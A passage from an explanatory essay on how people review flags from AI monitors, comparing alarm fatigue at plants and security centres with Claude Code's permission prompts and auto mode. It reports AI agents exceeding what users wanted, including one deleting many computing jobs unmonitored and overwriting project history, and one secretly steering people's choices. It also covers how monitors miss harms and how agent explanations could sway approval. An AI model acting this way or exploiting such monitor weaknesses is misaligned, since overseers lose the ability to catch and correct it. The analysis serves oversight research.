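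Computer security teams have had this problem for longer. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, cites measurements from one large operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. Some of the other alerts may have been nuisances rather than false alarms, but an analyst has to open them either way.

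A more widely quoted figure is less reliable. Vectra AI, which sells security software, reported from a 2023 survey that security teams get 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them and find 83% to be false. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) repeats these numbers. But teams can't know how many of the alerts they leave untouched are false, and Vectra benefits if the problem looks large. The survey also implies that 17% of alerts are right, which is 1,700 times the share in the measured operation, so the two sources probably counted different things.

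Most of a monitor's flags can be right when it looks for something common. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems looked for errors in scientific papers, and a panel judged the flags they raised on 15 clean papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. For the leading systems, the panel found only 3% of flags about general issues clearly false, perhaps because nearly every paper has some weakness worth mentioning. Flags about mathematics were clearly false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

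### Reviewing by habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask the user's permission before it runs commands or changes files. Fixed rules determine which actions the user has to judge, so the prompts are a crude monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

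Users who approve nearly every command may still be checking them. If 999 of every 1,000 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Finding out whether people are checking requires planting a dangerous command, which Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

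This is strong evidence for the prediction about habit. People also did worse as the prompts went by, the kind of decline that the experiments on the simulated plant did not find. The decline is less certain, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers had no files of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer would be, but they also knew that somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic ran the study to compare people with one of its own products.

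Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan is in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted, while a command may take work to understand. The difference fits the view that people check when checking is easy. But users also have more reasons to reject a plan, because a safe plan may still not be what they want.

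Many users turn off the permission prompts altogether, much as operators override an alarm that keeps going off in cold weather. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports a more favorable view of experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent and intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving each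 step.

That would be a sensible way to supervise work that is easy to undo. The most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These users were evidently following the work, but their interruptions don't show that they would have noticed a harmful action when the work seemed to be going well. Users who approve every step can refuse one instead of interrupting, so interruptions would rise after a switch to automatic approval even if users paid no more attention than before.

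If repeated requests wear reviewers down, a company may get better oversight by asking them less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument by comparing a guard that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. Its results come from a model of a reviewer who gets tired, not from human participants. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the same problem "oversight saturation" and adds that reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need for the job.

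The testers' results give a rough idea of the tradeoff between showing a reviewer more cases and keeping the reviewer fresh. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous actions they see when fresh and 5% when tired. Sending few enough cases to keep the reviewer fresh then catches more dangerous actions than sending everything, provided the monitor passes on more than about 30% of them. That is a low threshold for a monitor, but 17% is still a poor catch rate for a reviewer.

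### Changes in the AI or its work

Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so an update affects all of them at once, as a frost affects every machine in a fleet. New work can have a similar effect. Suppose the company in the example gives its agents a new kind of task that makes up 2% of their actions, and the monitor wrongly flags one in ten of these. That adds 2,000 false flags a day, bringing the total to about three times what it was. Because the new flags look alike, reviewers would soon explain them all the same way. If the day's one harmful action was part of the new work, they would probably apply the same explanation to it, as Enbridge's staff did with the leak at Marshall.

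No AI company seems to have published a direct test, which would compare false flags in the weeks before and after a new model or task arrived. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the share of mathematics flags that were clearly false was more than twice as high for machine learning papers as for astrophysics papers, which suggests that a company could see a similar jump when it moves its agents from one kind of work to another. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that people almost always review a transcript within a week, and within a few days during early deployments. Presumably the company expects more trouble when a model is new.

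Updating a monitor also changes which cases it gets wrong. Apollo Research tested the software that now approves commands in Claude Code, and Anthropic used the results to improve it. In a new round of tests, the updated version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This was a clear improvement overall, but a reviewer who had learned which cases the old version handled well would now be wrong about a few of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that a monitor calibrated last quarter can look the same to its reviewers while sending them different cases, and recommends recording which configuration produced each verdict.

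A sudden cluster of flags can also overwhelm reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff handle 50 a week. At that rate the review would take 100 weeks, though they accept that people could work faster in an emergency. Staff could also treat thousands of similar flags as one case, as analysts can with alarms set off by a cold spell, but they would first have to establish that the flags had the same cause.

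### Accepting flags without checking

Nobody seems to have varied the precision of an AI monitor and recorded how its reviewers responded, as researchers did on the simulated plant. The closest evidence comes from security analysts who work with AI assistants. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate signs of intrusion. The AI and the analysts agreed on 72 tickets and disagreed outright on seven. In all seven, the AI had drafted a verdict of malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

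One of the seven was clearly the AI's mistake. A computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. Some password-stealing programs also use this website, and the alert linked to a page about one of them for reference only. The AI reported that program as if it were on the computer, even though it had also noted that the computer's records showed no matching activity. The analyst rejected the verdict, so at least this analyst was not accepting everything the AI wrote.

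The other six are harder to interpret, because none was a clear error by the AI. The analysts may have had information the AI lacked, or may have dismissed real threats out of habit. No analyst overruled a verdict of benign. Either the AI missed nothing in these tickets, or nobody looked for what it had missed. On the simulated plant, busy people stopped checking green lights sooner than red ones, so the second possibility deserves a test. The 72 agreements don't show whether analysts checked the AI's work, since they would agree with a correct verdict either way.

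Researchers can separate these possibilities by planting errors. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) had 167 security analysts sort 25 emails each. The AI rarely made mistakes, so the researchers created five false positives and ten false negatives to measure how its errors affected the analysts' diligence. One group saw the AI's verdicts and knew they were right about 80% of the time for malicious emails and about 95% for the others. Another group got the emails in the same order, with the suspicious ones first, but without any mention of AI. Comparing these two groups separates the effect of the verdicts from the effect of the ordering, which matters because a company could keep the ordering and hide the verdicts.

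### Whether better monitors would solve the problem

Better monitoring could greatly reduce false alarms, but how much depends partly on whether monitors make the same mistakes. If a second monitor with a 0.1% false alarm rate checks every flag from the first, and their errors are independent, only one harmless action in a million is flagged by both. The company in the example would then get about one false flag a day along with its one true flag. However, if a shared weakness makes the monitors agree on 10% of the false flags, about 100 false flags a day remain and precision is only 1%. Two monitors built on similar models could easily share a weakness, as two methods that read the same faulty sensor do.

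Anthropic's auto mode, introduced in March 2026 to replace permission prompts, uses two checks. A quick check looks at each risky action, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the quick check has flagged. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) reports that the slower check cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, in a test on 52 real cases. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

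At 0.4%, a million actions a day would still produce 4,000 false flags. Auto mode can handle that many because it doesn't send them to a person. When the software blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. False alarms therefore usually lead to just one retry each, so the threshold rule for plants would justify accepting many of them.

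In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the total to 943, a gain of about half a percentage point. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its plans in August 2026. Based on these figures, that was a reasonable choice for routine work, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

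Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

AI can also take over much of the investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested a system, AIDA, on 1,247 security alerts. It missed seven attacks, substantially fewer than the five other approaches in the study. Agents in the earlier approaches often took empty search results as evidence of safety and dismissed real attacks. The paper recommends judging missed attacks together with the share of alerts that still go to analysts, because a system that sent every alert to an analyst would miss no attacks itself but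 would save no work.

According to research on complacency, better monitors change the mistakes reviewers make but don't eliminate them. If a monitor sends two flags a day and one is right, a reviewer has the time and a good reason to check both. If 99 flags in 100 are right, checking seldom changes anything, and most people on the simulated plant had already stopped checking at 90%. Conklin and colleagues cite research showing that complacency gets worse when people are busy and when the automation's reliability is constant.

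Missed harms are an even harder problem for the reviewer. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions misses one every ten days in the example, and that action is among ten million unflagged ones. Random spot checks would almost never find it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that audits include the kinds of cases in which the monitor is expected to fail, which makes finding missed harms much more likely.

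Conklin and colleagues propose keeping submarine crews in practice by regularly sending them cases that the software could have handled alone. The crews' screens would mix signs of a real intrusion with warnings about printer software and some warnings that never clear. The system would send fewer low-value alerts when the boat's own data suggested that the crew was busy. Nobody has tested this design. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring how many planted flaws get past both the monitors and the people, as US airports do with images of fictitious weapons on X-ray screens. They know of no public test of this kind for the human reviewers at AI companies.

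The tester experiment doesn't support dropping human review, even though people added so little. It measured people who had to approve a stream of mostly safe commands while doing other work. On the simulated plant, people with an easy check and no extra task were nearly always right, even at 10% precision. A reviewer with a few well-chosen cases, enough time and the relevant records works in conditions more like those.

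### How far the comparison with plants holds

Plant alarms may help predict how people will oversee AI monitors because base rates work the same way for AI actions as for machine bearings, and the people who judge the flags have the same limited time and attention. The approval data from Claude Code largely match what one would expect from the alarm research. But AI oversight is a new job, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes applying Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation" in industrial process control to software agents as an analogy that nobody has measured.

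Unlike a pump, an AI can change its behaviour in response to monitoring. A worn bearing heats up the same way whether or not it is monitored, so last year's detection rate is a fair guide to this year's unless the plant changes. But if developers train an AI model to avoid flags, for example, the training may favour bad behaviour that the monitor misses as well as good behaviour. A change of fuel in a boiler also causes errors, but it doesn't favour the faults that the detector misses. The most capable AI models are getting harder to oversee, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The plant evidence may therefore make AI oversight look easier than it is.

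Speed matters as well. At Waterford, operators had almost five hours between the first alert and the shutdown, which was fast for a plant. Pistillo and colleagues recount an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. Stopping the agent then took 2.5 hours. The response was prompt by plant standards, but an agent can do a great deal in that time.

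Plants also eventually find out whether most serious alarms were right. Inspectors at Waterford opened the generator and saw the crack. But whether an AI's action was harmful can depend on what the user agreed to, and people may dispute that. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, auto mode had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the software treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

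Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's own account, describes an agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs. No monitor covered the agent, so staff discovered the deletions from the damage. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

In other cases the record exists but nobody reads it. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest of several incidents in the company's tests happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. AI companies can reread a stored transcript months later, while a plant can't re-examine a bearing it has thrown away. But reviewers get the kind of feedback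 that helped people in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment only if somebody rereads the transcripts and tells them the result.

Finally, a language model can write a fluent argument that an action is dangerous or harmless, like the companion's story about the password-stealing program, while the bearing model produces a score and a chart. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial at Anthropic in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. They do not report how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the effect is unclear.

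An argument can also help the reviewer if it cites evidence that takes seconds to check, such as a line in a log. Conklin and colleagues describe a study of analysts in a working security centre, which concluded that they should be shown evidence instead of recommendations. Anthropic applies a similar rule in auto mode, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. Anthropic tested a version that also received the explanations and the results of earlier commands, and it was worse at detecting actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A company could protect its human reviewers in the same way by hiding the monitor's reasoning until they have recorded a judgement, as in the experiment proposed for VIPER.
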